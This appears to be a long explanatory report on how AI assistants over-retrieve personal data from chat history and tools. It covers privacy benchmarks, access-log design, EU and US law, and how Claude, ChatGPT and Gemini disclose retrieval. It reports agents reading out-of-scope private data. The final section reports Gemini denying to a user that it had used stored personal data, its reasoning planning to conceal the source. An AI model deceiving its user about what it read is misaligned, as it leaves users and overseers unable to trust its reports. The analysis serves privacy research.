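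| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03% | 48.22% | 48.73% | 36.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46% | 51.95% | 53.91% | – |

Claude Sonnet 4 exposed out-of-scope data in about 614 of the 1,182 cases (51.95%). About 551 of these exposures occurred in the roughly 1,022 cases the model completed, and the other 63 in the 160 cases it failed to complete. The researchers built every case around an opportunity to read too much, so these numbers do not show that the model over-retrieves in half of all everyday tasks.

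Models that completed more tasks also tended to over-retrieve more. The rank correlation was 0.818, where 1 means identical rankings. With only ten models, this is a rough guide, and part of the explanation may be that a weak agent opens few files of any kind. GPT-5.1, an important exception, completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with well under half the exposure rate, so a capable agent does not have to read this much.

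Checking only the answers would have missed most of the exposures. In about 396 of Claude Sonnet 4's 614 cases, the answer revealed none of the sensitive facts on the researchers' list. When the researchers then switched off the tools and asked the model directly about the fact in question, it disclosed the fact in about 343 of those 396 cases. The model may have inferred some of these facts. On average across the ten models, 13% of all cases ended with the model disclosing a listed fact even though the researchers had detected no out-of-scope retrieval.

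### Instructions and labels

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. *PrivacyPeek* tested three instructions on Llama-3.3-70B, which had an exposure rate of 29.44% without them. Asking the model to think about private information before answering lowered the rate to 22.93%. Telling the model that it was a privacy-aware assistant lowered the rate to 20.56%, and adding a list of protected categories, such as health and financial records, lowered it to 16.75%.

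The researchers gave this last instruction to four more models, and it removed 24% to 43% of each model's exposures. Their abstract calls that a small fraction, which seems too harsh, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 still over-retrieved in more than a third of cases. The instruction also told the models to refuse some requests about named people, so part of the improvement may come from refusals.

Such instructions seem to work better when the sources are labelled. In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks that each lacked one fact. The agent could get that fact by asking the user, consulting a public source or opening a confidential one. To book a ride from the airport, for example, it needed the arrival terminal, which was on a public flight-tracking page and also in the user's travel account, next to passport details. Without guidance, the agents opened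 the confidential source in 30% of completed runs, rising to 45% when the user was unavailable.

A general instruction to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the 30% by only about one percentage point. Labels stating how intrusive each source was lowered it by 7 points, and the two together lowered it by 15. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) also found that labels and an instruction work best together, for tools with different levels of authority. Irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. The instruction probably works better with relevant labels because a model can only choose the least intrusive source if it can identify which one that is.

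*PrivacySkills* treats asking the user as the least intrusive option. In the dinner example, the assistant could ask "Does anyone have dietary requirements?" and learn about the coeliac disease without opening an old chat. It would also learn about the guests' allergies, which are probably not in the user's history. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, tells Claude to try a suitable tool before asking. That saves the user a question, but asking is often better when the tool searches private chats.

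### Personal data in outgoing tool calls

Once personal data is in the context, the model can pass it on, for example through a tool call, which sends data to the company that runs the outside service. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The weather service needs only a city and a date, but the agent sends the hospital's name and street address, which strongly suggest that the user has cancer.

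Li and Xu wrote 20 everyday requests containing personal details and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model received every request twice, once with a standard prompt and once with instructions to share as little as possible. Under the standard prompt, 81–88% of the tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data. The privacy instructions reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. All three models put "Couples Counseling" and the therapist's name in the title of a calendar event, where "Appointment" would have been enough. The sample is small, and the percentages are probably much higher than in general use because every request contained something private.

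As a remedy, Li and Xu built *middleware*, software that sits between the model and its tools. It intercepts each call, looks for sensitive items, and infers from the tool's description which ones the tool needs. It then deletes the others or makes them less specific.

To measure the effect, they give each call a privacy cost, which is the sum of the scores of its sensitive items. An item's score is the product of three numbers: its sensitivity, from 1 to 4; its exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement; and either 0 if the tool needs the item or 1 if it doesn't. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. After the middleware replaces the location with "New York, NY", the privacy cost is 0.

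In 307 tool calls by live models, the middleware reduced the average cost by 81.2% for Llama, 90.0% for GPT-4o and 92.0% for Claude. The typical delay was under two milliseconds. A slower version, which also uses a language model to check whether each item is essential, reduced the average cost by 85.1–95.6%.

These results look better than they are, because the cost counts only the items that the software detects. The standard version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and the rest went through uncounted. Li and Xu also report that all the rewritten calls were valid, meaning only that they had the right format and kept the necessary fields. When they ran 20 scenarios to the end on mock services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which the middleware had removed the address.

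The same issue arises when ChatGPT uses memory to word a web search, as OpenAI says it may. The user might not have mentioned the personal detail in the current conversation, and so has less reason to expect it to be shared. In OpenAI's restaurant example, "gluten-free restaurants" would usually be enough, while "restaurants for someone with coeliac disease" adds a diagnosis. The longer query might find kitchens that take more care over traces of flour, so even this small reduction could make the results less useful. Li and Xu's users typed their personal details into the request, so the study doesn't show how often stored history ends up in a query. Middleware of this kind could trim such a query, but only after the model had read the old chat.

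### When relevance is unknown in advance

The main objection to a minimum scope is that an assistant often cannot know what is relevant until it has looked. *PrivacyPeek* largely avoids this problem. In the cases about excess fields, for instance, the agent can list a record's field names without seeing their contents, then request only the glucose level. A chat history has no such list, so the assistant can't ask for a chat about coeliac disease that it doesn't know exists.

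The objection is a good reason not to condemn every search that turns up something irrelevant, but a weaker reason to let the model read widely, because software can search much of the history and show the model only a little of it. *JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that works this way. It divides past conversations into short cards, each containing one fact or event in about 20 tokens. For each new question, a planner chooses between a narrow search, which uses the question as worded, and a broad one, which adds up to two rewordings. In both cases the answering model receives only the ten best cards.

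On 500 questions about long chat histories, GPT-4.1-mini answered 71.2% correctly with the narrow search and 76.6% with the broad one. Accuracy rose to 83.4% when the planner could choose between the two searches for each question, or reopen the original conversation when a card left out too much detail. Giving the model the entire history was more intrusive and took about 65 times as many tokens per question, but only 77.2% of the answers were correct.

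Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, not privacy. One of the ten cards could still mention the divorce. But a card that records only that the user cannot eat gluten reveals much less than an excerpt from the surrounding conversation, so smaller units would help even if the model's search stayed the same.

Another option is to search in stages, starting narrow and widening only if necessary. For the dinner, the assistant could try "food restrictions", then "health", then the recent chats. *JustMem* does not test this, since its planner chooses the breadth beforehand. Suppose a narrow search returns 3 excerpts and a broad one returns 20 others. If the narrow search succeeds with probability *p*, the assistant reads 3 + 20(1 − *p*) excerpts on average. This is fewer than the 20 it would read in a broad search alone only if *p* is above 15%.

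For dietary restrictions, *p* may well be lower, because most people have none. The first search of their history finds no answer, however well the model words it, and the assistant then widens the search. Without a rule for when to stop, the assistant would read the most about the people whose history contains nothing relevant. A sensible rule would be to ask the user after the first unsuccessful search.

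### The cost of retrieving too little

An assistant that rarely searches will sometimes miss a fact that matters. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has told an assistant about a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a recipe for macarons, which are made with almond flour. Several memory systems could state the allergy when asked about it but failed to apply it to the recipe.

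The researchers wrote 125 tasks of this kind, many of them about health and safety. When GPT-5-mini had the relevant fact in its context, it used the fact in 84.0% of tasks. When a memory system had to retrieve the fact first, the best of six systems reached only 14.4%. Searching repeatedly did not help. One system could search up to fifteen times and still scored only 4.8% or 7.2%, depending on how it compared texts. Its queries all started from the wording of the request, and a request for macarons does not resemble a note about an allergy. To find the note, the model has to consider that macarons contain almonds before it searches.

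Li and colleagues made the benchmark deliberately difficult. They discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the stored fact was too similar to the request. The dinner question is easier, since food restrictions are an obvious thing to check before suggesting a menu. A closer match to the benchmark would be a person with coeliac disease who asks for a soy marinade, because soy sauce usually contains wheat. The scoring does not penalise needless warnings, so an assistant that mentioned allergies in every recipe would do well.

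Preloading a short profile of the user, at most 200 lines long, raised the score to 68.8%. Li and colleagues do not recommend this for real products, because the model would receive the whole profile in every conversation. But a single saved line about gluten might expose less than repeated searches through old chats. Claude's default of keeping health information out of memory therefore has a drawback, and a user with coeliac disease may be better off letting Claude save that one fact.

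### Chat history, connected accounts and newer models

*PrivacyPeek* uses office files and records, and its newest models date from 2025. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to stored history. Its 62 scenarios involve a fictional user, Emma, whose assistant can read her email, calendar, contacts and files. In one, Emma asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant looks up the manager and her meetings, and the tools also return fertility appointments and emails about IVF.

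Across seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, between 24% and 40% of final outputs leaked something inappropriate, but 82–94% of scenarios had a privacy violation at some stage. The second range includes cases in which Emma's own request contained too much, so it is not a rate of over-retrieval. It also depends on how violations are detected. For GPT-5, a language model acting as judge found violations in 82% of scenarios, while a keyword search found them in 53%.

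*AgentSCOPE* reports that tools returning too much caused more violations than queries asking for too much. The same could happen in Claude's chat search, as with the excerpt that covered both quarterly projections and a baby shower. Training the model to write better queries would not separate the two topics, so the search tool itself would have to return less.

*OP-Bench* (2026) tested conversational memory systems and found that they retrieved many entries even when the user's question was unrelated to any earlier topic. The systems, not the model, triggered these retrievals, so replacing the model's choice with a filter would not necessarily reduce over-retrieval, though the result does not show how a model would use its own discretion. The irrelevant entries also distorted the answers. Google acknowledges a similar fault in Gemini, which may recommend only running socks to a user with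 an upcoming marathon.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) preloads the memories of invented users, so it measures what models disclose, not what they retrieve. Over one task, GPT-5 inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the personal details it should have withheld. Over 40 tasks the share rose to 9.6%, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. Instructions to protect privacy tended to make models share everything or nothing. A small risk in each conversation can therefore add up, which is a reason to keep unneeded data out of the context.

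*PrivacyFlow* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it does not count reading sensitive data as a privacy failure unless the agent passes the data on. This is defensible when an assistant reads its own user's email, since no other person learns anything. It is harder to defend if the data remains available in later steps, as it did in *PrivacyPeek*. Either way, *PrivacyFlow* cannot show whether newer models over-retrieve less, because it does not count reading alone.

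Logs from real use could show this. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) proposes studying them as researchers once studied search engine queries, to learn what agents retrieve, when, and how often it is unhelpful. For chat search, the companies that run the assistants are the ones that could collect such logs.

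## What a record of each retrieval should contain

A company needs an access log to measure how often its assistant over-retrieves, or to explain to a user why a chat about a divorce influenced a conversation about dinner. Proposals for logging what agents do go back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024), which suggested three ways of tracking them: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and activity logs for investigating incidents. The logs would record an agent's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls and their results, and could have a separate category for how the agent manages its memory.

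Chan and colleagues suggested that both the company running the agent and the company providing a tool could keep logs. If an agent books a flight, for example, an investigator can compare the agent's log with the airline's record of the booking. A search of past chats usually has no second record, because the same company runs the model, the search tool and the store. If that company doesn't log the search, there is probably no record of it.

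### A sample entry

Suppose a user asks what to cook for six people, and the model searches the old chats for "health". The search tool finds three excerpts. Excerpt A is about bread and coeliac disease, B is about sleeping badly after the divorce, and C is about a gym membership. To save space, the software passes only A and B to the model. An entry for this invented search might look like this:

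| Field | Sample entry | What nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 November 2026, 18:02:11 | Was search switched on at that moment? |
| Conversation | Chat 7f3a, after the user's first message | What had the user asked for? |
| Trigger | The model, with no request from the user | Did the user, the model or a filter start the search? |
| Tool and query | Past-chat search, "health" | Would a narrower query have been enough? |
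| Items returned | Excerpts A, B and C | Did the search tool find too much? |
| Items placed in context | Excerpts A and B | What did the model read? |
| Versions | Model 4.2, instructions 118, search tool 31 | Has the company already changed whatever caused this? |
| Permission | "Search past chats", on by default since 2 March | Did the user ever choose to allow this? |
| Stated reason | "Check for dietary needs" (model's words) | What reason did the model give at the time? |

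The log needs separate fields for what the search returned and what reached the model. *Mi-Memory* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026), a design for assistants that work across phones, cars and homes, likewise separates the evidence a system selects from the context it then builds, because an error can start at either step. In the sample, a log of returned items alone would wrongly suggest that the model had received the excerpt about the gym. If the software had dropped excerpt B instead, the model would not have received the information about the divorce, and a complaint about it would be unfounded.

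The entry should also identify the excerpts the model read. One chat may cover several subjects, so a reviewer who knows only the chat can't tell which part the model read. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed logging system for agents, adds a hash of each retrieved source. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if anyone edits the text. If the user later corrects a saved memory, its new hash won't match the recorded one, so a reviewer can tell that the model read a different version but can't recover the old wording from the hash.

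The version field has to cover the assistant's instructions as well as the model, since a company can make an assistant search more often just by changing its instructions. The permission field should record the setting at the time and how it came to be on. If a sub-agent ran the search, the entry also needs the details that *Agent Flight Recorder* requires for delegated work: which agent requested the search, a link to that agent's own log entry, and how much authority it passed on.

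### Standards for tracing agents

No common standard covers all these fields. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source research assistant, cites a recent survey that found no shared scheme for what to record about an agent's run.

The most general starting point is PROV-DM, the World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 model for describing where data came from. In its terms, excerpt A is an entity, the search is an activity that used the chat history, and the language model is an agent with some responsibility for the search. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for language-model agents, argues that logs for such agents should be able to record further relations, such as which evidence supports a claim in an answer and how retrieved text influenced a later tool call. The second relation would help if the assistant read about coeliac disease and then put the diagnosis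 into a web search.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI. According to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), these conventions give model calls, agent steps and tool executions a common format. A chat search would fit as a tool execution, so the log would record the time, the tool and the search's place in the sequence. But using the common format doesn't guarantee a record of whether the user asked for the search or which setting allowed it, so a company would have to make sure it logs both.

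### Tracing a saved memory to its source

An entry is less useful if the retrieved item is a note the assistant wrote. If the log shows that the model read the saved memory "avoids gluten", a reviewer can't check whether the user was talking about themselves or a friend unless the memory links back to the chat it came from.

Researchers seem to have neglected these links. Ding and colleagues surveyed 153 works on provenance, but most covered static logging, which records events without maintaining the links between a memory and its sources. Without those links, they argue, an audit becomes "after-the-fact guessing" about which memory caused a behaviour. They also reviewed the public documentation of deployed assistants and found that the controls usually only allow editing memories or switching them off. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a census, so the count is best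 read as a sign of where researchers have put their effort.

### Searches that did not happen

If the assistant suggests wheat pasta and the log shows no search, the model may have had the tool and not used it, the user may have switched search off, or the software may have failed to write to the log. Most of this ambiguity would go away if the log had a line for each reply recording which retrieval tools were available and how often the model called them, such as "past-chat search available, 0 calls". Numbering the entries would help reveal missing ones.

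This line would show that the model could have searched, but not that it considered searching. A company could also require the model to output "no search needed", with a reason, before each reply. That would make the record clearer, but the reason is a self-report, and having to consider searching every time may well make the model search more. This requirement is probably better suited to tests than to everyday use.

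A search that software prevented is easier to log. *Agent Flight Recorder* records the action a model proposed separately from the action that ran, along with the result of any check in between. If a filter blocks a search for "divorce", the log still contains the query and the refusal. A gate that routes a question about dinner to be answered without personalisation can be logged the same way, because it is also software with an input and an output.

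### System logs and self-reports

In the sample entry, software records every field directly except the stated reason, which the model writes, so the log should label that field as a self-report. If the user later asks what the assistant consulted, it might truthfully mention an old chat about bread but leave out the divorce. It could also name a chat it never opened. The system's log can be used to check for both errors if it covers every route by which stored history reaches the model.

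*K-Dense BYOK* takes the record "out of the agent's hands entirely", whereas some other systems capture an agent's decisions by adding recording code to the agent's own program. When its recorder reaches a limit, it marks the affected step as incomplete instead of silently shortening the record. Chat search needs the same precaution because the sensitive sentence may be near the end of a long excerpt.

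A further safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that a US government cybersecurity centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. An assistant whose tools only search chats is fairly unlikely to alter its log. The company could do so much more easily, and could then rebuild the whole chain. Storing hashes outside the company's control makes this harder, and *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain to do that. An intact chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, so it would not reveal that the software had logged the wrong excerpt.

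Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out on the grounds that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* argues that nobody can, in general, faithfully reconstruct the reasoning later from the state of the system. For chat search, a one-line reason is a sensible compromise. It preserves an explanation from the time of the decision and exposes less private information, such as details about a person's health, than pages of reasoning would.

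The log shows that the model received the text about the divorce, but neither the log nor the stated reason can prove which excerpt influenced the menu. A reviewer would have to test whether the divorce text changed the answer.

### Two records that can disagree

In May 2026, OpenAI added "memory sources" to ChatGPT, which lists saved memories, past chats or files used to personalise an answer. Many companies already log what their own systems fetch for a model, so that staff can trace a bad answer to its cause. VentureBeat (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's list gives some businesses a second record. This list is separate from the companies' own logs and may be incomplete.

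Suppose an employee asks ChatGPT to draft a quotation for a customer. The company's log shows that its software fetched a price list and a contract, but ChatGPT's display lists the price list and an old chat. The contract may be missing from the display because ChatGPT didn't use it or because the display is incomplete. The old chat may be missing from the log because it came from OpenAI's store, which the company's software never searched. Even if everything in both records is accurate, an investigator couldn't combine them into one account.

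VentureBeat calls the display "model-reported context", which would make it a self-report. But OpenAI's announcement, as quoted there, doesn't establish whether the model or the surrounding software compiles the list, which affects how far the list should be trusted. The article describes a risk but gives no case in which the two records conflicted.

It advises deciding in advance which record counts. That helps staff act consistently, but it doesn't fill the gaps in the record they choose. The company that runs the assistant could do better by generating the display from its access log and giving both the same entry numbers. The display could still be shorter than the log, but an investigator could look up in the log whatever the display left out.

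### What Anthropic's business customers can obtain

Anthropic publishes enough about its logs to compare them with the sample entry. Enterprise customers can export an audit log covering the past 180 days. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists 35 types of event, such as signing in, uploading a file and creating, renaming or deleting a conversation, but it doesn't list searches of past chats. The list may be out of date, because it also omits the organisation's memory switch, which Anthropic says elsewhere it logs. The export identifies chats by number and doesn't include their titles or content.

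A second record, the Activity Feed, covers hundreds of event types and keeps entries for six years. It records who did what and when, but not the text of prompts or replies. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* doesn't mention an event for a model searching old chats. It lists seven types of actor, including users, administrators' keys, Anthropic itself and automated systems, but not the model. Mistral AI's *Audit logs* also omits the model, listing only a human user, an API key (a credential that lets software use the service) and the system. In either scheme, a retrieval initiated by the model would have to appear under another actor.

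Entries in the feed are also easy to misread. The event "claude_chat_viewed" means that an app loaded a chat from Anthropic's servers, possibly in the background, so it doesn't establish that a person looked at the chat. Some processes that Anthropic runs on a user's behalf also appear under that user's name. An investigator who didn't know this might accuse someone of opening a chat they had never seen.

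For some products, customers can obtain much more. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, transcripts of Claude Code, its programming agent, and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, include tool calls and their results. If an agent searched a folder of medical letters, a reviewer could read both the query and the results. Each text is cut at 10,000 bytes by default, or at about a megabyte on request. The transcripts omit the model's written reasoning and the tool definitions, and for sessions on a user's own machine they also omit the system prompt. The reviewer therefore could not see the full instructions the agent was following.

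Anthropic logs less for companies that build their own products on Claude. Its *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* states that the compliance service for these companies "does not log inference activities", which include what the model does, so they have to keep their own record of each search. Some can also use a service that logs when Anthropic's staff look at their content. *Access Transparency* explains that a manual view generates an event in this log, while automated processing, such as running the model, does not, however many sensitive documents the model reads. There are good practical reasons for this, since the model processes text constantly.

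All of this concerns what customers can see. Anthropic may keep more detailed logs internally, and people with individual accounts don't have access to the Enterprise logs.

### Hospital files and bank records

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record activity in systems that hold electronic health information and to review those records regularly. A hospital can use the records to discover that an employee opened a neighbour's file, even if the employee didn't change it or tell anyone. The rule doesn't specify which fields the records must contain.

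Patients have weaker rights to this information than hospitals do. They can ask for an account of certain disclosures to outsiders, but it excludes disclosures for treatment and payment, and it doesn't cover staff who only viewed the record. HIPAA is a useful model for an access log, but it generally doesn't apply when someone tells an ordinary consumer chatbot about a diagnosis, so it doesn't give the person with coeliac disease a right to see one.

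In June 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-579/21 that the GDPR entitles people to know when and why their personal data was consulted. The case concerned an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S who was also its customer. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had looked up his customer data several times in late 2013, and in May 2018 he asked the bank who had done so, when and why. The bank said it had been checking for a possible conflict of interest, but refused to name the staff. The court held that people are not generally entitled to the names of employees who acted on the employer's instructions, unless they need the names to exercise their rights effectively, and even then the employees' own rights must be taken into account.

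The ruling concerned people reading records, not language models retrieving them. But the GDPR covers retrieval as well as consultation, so it is reasonable to think a user could ask when an assistant searched their old chats and for what purpose. The court's reason for protecting employees' names would not apply to a model's version number. A company could give the purpose as "to personalise your replies" every time, and the user would learn little from that. With the trigger and the query from the sample entry, the company could give a far more informative answer.

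The case also shows why it matters how long logs are kept. The employee made his request more than four years after the lookups, so a log covering only the past 180 days would not have included them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide and use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For certain systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, the log must include at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. This is the closest the Act comes to the sample entry, but it doesn't require logging the input when a search finds no match. Applied to chat history, the same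 rule would leave out some revealing queries.

Under an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, these duties will start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

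Searching private chats does not by itself make a general assistant high-risk under the AI Act, though an employer's use of one to rank job applicants may. The GDPR is therefore the more important law for most searches of stored history. It also governs the logs themselves, because the AI Act leaves data protection law in force for personal data processed under the Act's own duties, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

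### The log as a sensitive profile

A person may have two thousand old chats, most of them about nothing private, but a year's log of the assistant's queries, such as "fertility clinic", "overdraft" and "custody", is much shorter and leads a reader straight to the most private ones. Loomba and Leong note that stored memories may legally be an ordinary database of personal information, with duties of access, correction, deletion, retention and security. The same reasoning applies to a log of searches through those memories.

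One way to reduce the risk is to keep no log. Chan and colleagues point out that software can monitor activity as it happens without storing it, much as a message filter can delete harmful content without saving every conversation. But such monitoring finds only problems it can recognise at the time. It would catch a forbidden search for "divorce" but wouldn't help a user who finds out a year later that an assistant passed on a health detail.

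If a company does keep a log, it has to decide for how long. Current periods vary widely:

| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Google's "no-logging" option for business customers, as described in 2024 | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's audit log export | Past 180 days |
| High-risk systems' logs under the AI Act | At least six months |
| Anthropic's Activity Feed | Six years |
| Transcripts of Claude sessions on users' machines | Six years by default; 30 days in organisations set up for HIPAA |

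The last row is the most worrying for privacy because those transcripts can contain the retrieved text as well as a record of the retrieval. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* says that organisations can set a shorter period.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of the security of open agent systems, suggests logging hashes of a tool call's inputs and outputs instead of the text. This protects long excerpts reasonably well but offers little protection for short queries. An ordinary computer can hash every word in a dictionary within seconds and find the one that matches the logged hash, such as "divorce". Mixing in a secret key stops outsiders from doing this, but not the company that holds the key. A reviewer also can't tell from a hash whether the query was too broad. It therefore makes more sense to hash the excerpts and protect the queries in some other way.

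Ding and colleagues observe that a log designed so that nobody can remove an entry conflicts with a person's right to have data erased. A log can partly avoid this conflict by storing references to the content instead of the content itself. Since September 2026, Anthropic's feed has omitted file names, even from older entries, so customers have to look them up by number. Once someone deletes the file, the lookup fails. If chat search were logged this way, the entry would still show that the model had read excerpt B, but after the user deleted the chat, nobody could use the log to find out what B was about.

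Restricting access protects the readable parts of the record. Anthropic requires separate permissions for event records and chat content, and it logs any reading of either through its compliance service. Restrictions are especially important at work, where an employer might learn of an employee's illness from the assistant's searches. But they have to cover every copy. Anthropic states that an organisation's owners can't view a member's individual memories, yet it includes memory entries in the organisation's data exports.

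A company could combine these measures by splitting each entry in two. It could keep the time, trigger, versions, permission and excerpt numbers for several years, because harm from a retrieval may take that long to discover. It could delete the query and the stated reason after a month or two, unless the user complained or a reviewer chose to check the entry. If the user in the dinner example complained a year later, the company could still confirm that the model had searched without a request and read two excerpts under a default setting, but it could no longer confirm that the model had searched for "health".

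## What users are shown when their history is consulted

Companies keep access logs mainly for their own staff. Users will probably never read one, so they have to rely on what the interface shows them. For example, someone planning dinner for six may get a menu without pasta and no explanation of why it was left out. An interface could show the query the model wrote, the items it read and the items it used in the answer, but most leave out at least one of these.

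### Five forms of disclosure

Suppose again that the model searches for "health" and reads the excerpts about coeliac disease and the divorce. The user might learn of this in any of five ways.

| Form | The query | Items read | Items used | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tool call | Yes, if the interface prints it | Yes, if the interface prints the results | No | While the assistant works |
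| Citation to an old chat | No | Only the cited chats | The cited chats | With the answer |
| Source panel | Usually not | Only the listed items | The listed items | After the answer |
| "Personalising" indicator | No | No | No | During or after the answer |
| Request for approval | Yes, the proposed query | No | No | Before the search |

Of the things a user might be shown, a visible tool call is the most similar to the access log. If it includes the search term, the user can see that the model searched for "health" when "food restrictions" might have been enough. But when software preloads a memory about gluten, the model makes no tool call, so the interface has none to show.

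For example, an assistant planning a menu might read two of the user's old chats, one about a friend who can't eat bread and one about a divorce, and use only the first. A citation links part of the reply to the chat it came from, so the user can check whether the assistant has mistaken the friend's dietary restriction for the user's own. The divorce chat would get no citation, because nothing in the menu comes from it. A source panel could list that chat too, provided the company includes everything the model read. An indicator such as "personalising" shows only that stored history played some part, though that may be enough to make a user ask about it.

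A request for approval is the only form of disclosure that lets the user stop the model from reading their old chats. However, the user has to decide before the search runs, when they can't know that a search for "health" will also match a chat about their divorce. Software could instead run the search, show the user the titles of the matching chats, and give the model only the ones the user selects. The user could then leave out the chat about the divorce, but few people would want to sort through old chats when they are only asking for a recipe.

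### What Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini display

When Claude searches past chats, it shows users the tool call and citations. Alongside the citations, Anthropic offers the option to delete specific conversations. It doesn't state whether the tool call shows the query or every excerpt. Saved memories are less visible. On the web and desktop, a crossed-out icon marks chats where the user has turned memory off, and chats with memory on have no icon. Anthropic doesn't describe any mark for replies that used a saved topic.

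The safeguards for saving are stricter. If the user has allowed sensitive topics, a notice appears above the message box whenever Claude saves one, and Claude doesn't save them on mobile apps too old to show the notice. A user who lets Claude remember the coeliac disease would therefore see a notice when Claude saves it, but might not see when a later reply uses it. Companies could apply the same rule to retrieval by blocking searches in apps that can't display them.

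ChatGPT mainly uses a source panel to show users which past chats it consulted. On 15 January 2026, OpenAI improved the search of past chats for Plus and Pro subscribers, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) promised that any past chat used to answer a question would appear as a source. TechRadar's *After today's big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026) describes a test on the same day. The writer typed "What was I asking you a year ago?", saw a brief "remembering" message, and received a summary of old questions about the films of Nicolas Winding Refn. A Sources button under the reply opened a panel with links to those chats. The panel mostly confirmed what the writer already knew, since they had asked for the history, and a display like this matters more when the user hasn't asked.

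OpenAI extended the panel to such cases on 5 May 2026, when it began rolling out memory sources to all consumer plans on the web. The panel could now also list custom instructions and, for some subscribers, Gmail messages. But OpenAI no longer promised a complete list. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the panel may show some of the most relevant past chats "instead of all the past chats it searched and referenced". (The January promise concerned questions about past chats, so it may still hold for those.)

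Shortening the list by relevance is reasonable for a user who wants to know where an answer came from, but it is a poor way to reveal over-retrieval, because the less relevant a private chat is, the less likely the user is to find out that the model read it. In the dinner example, the chat about bread would rank high, and the one about the divorce would be the first to be dropped.

OpenAI said it would make the view more comprehensive. For now, a reply without a panel is hard to interpret, because ChatGPT may have used no history or may have used some without listing it. VentureBeat also pointed out that the panel may not match a business's own logs.

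A user may be able to use the panel to open a source, correct or delete a saved memory, delete a chat, or mark a source as irrelevant. Removing a fact altogether takes more work because, according to OpenAI, the same information may remain in five places: the memory summary, saved memories, chats, library files and connected apps. If someone deletes the chat about bread, a saved memory may still mention the coeliac disease.

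Mistral AI's *Make Memory work for you* (2025) promises that users of the company's assistant, Le Chat, will always see when it recalls something, where the information came from and why it is relevant. Mistral compares this to "clickable receipts". The explanation of relevance could expose a poor reason for reading a private chat. But Mistral doesn't specify who or what writes this explanation, and if the model does, it is a self-report.

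Google promises less. According to its *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected sources, and users can ask if it doesn't. The page describes no "personalising" indicator. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in early 2026 that small icons for Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search had appeared beside personalised text. The consultant Glenn Gabe documented them on 28 January in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, where users could tap them for citations and then open the underlying material. The icons show which service an answer drew on, but not the query or anything Gemini read but didn't use. If neither an icon nor an explanation appears, the user has to ask the model, and its answer may be wrong.

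### A denial from Gemini

In August 2025, Google introduced Personal Context, a feature that saves details from past chats for use in later ones. It was on by default, according to The Decoder's *Google has launched a user-focused memory function for Gemini*. Three months later, the developer Jaka Jancar asked Gemini a basic programming question. The answer was ordinary until the end, where it mentioned that Jancar had previously used a tool called Alembic, according to *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, which quotes Jancar's post. When Jancar asked about this, Gemini denied having access to such information.

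Jancar then clicked "Show thinking", which displays reasoning text the model generates before its reply. Passages from this text appear in the Hacker News discussion of the post, copied on frontpage. One includes "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence." The text also sets out a plan to acknowledge only information from the current conversation and to offer an apologetic explanation. Jancar titled the post "I caught Google Gemini using my data and then covering it up", but clarified in the discussion that the accusation was against Gemini in that one conversation, not against Google.

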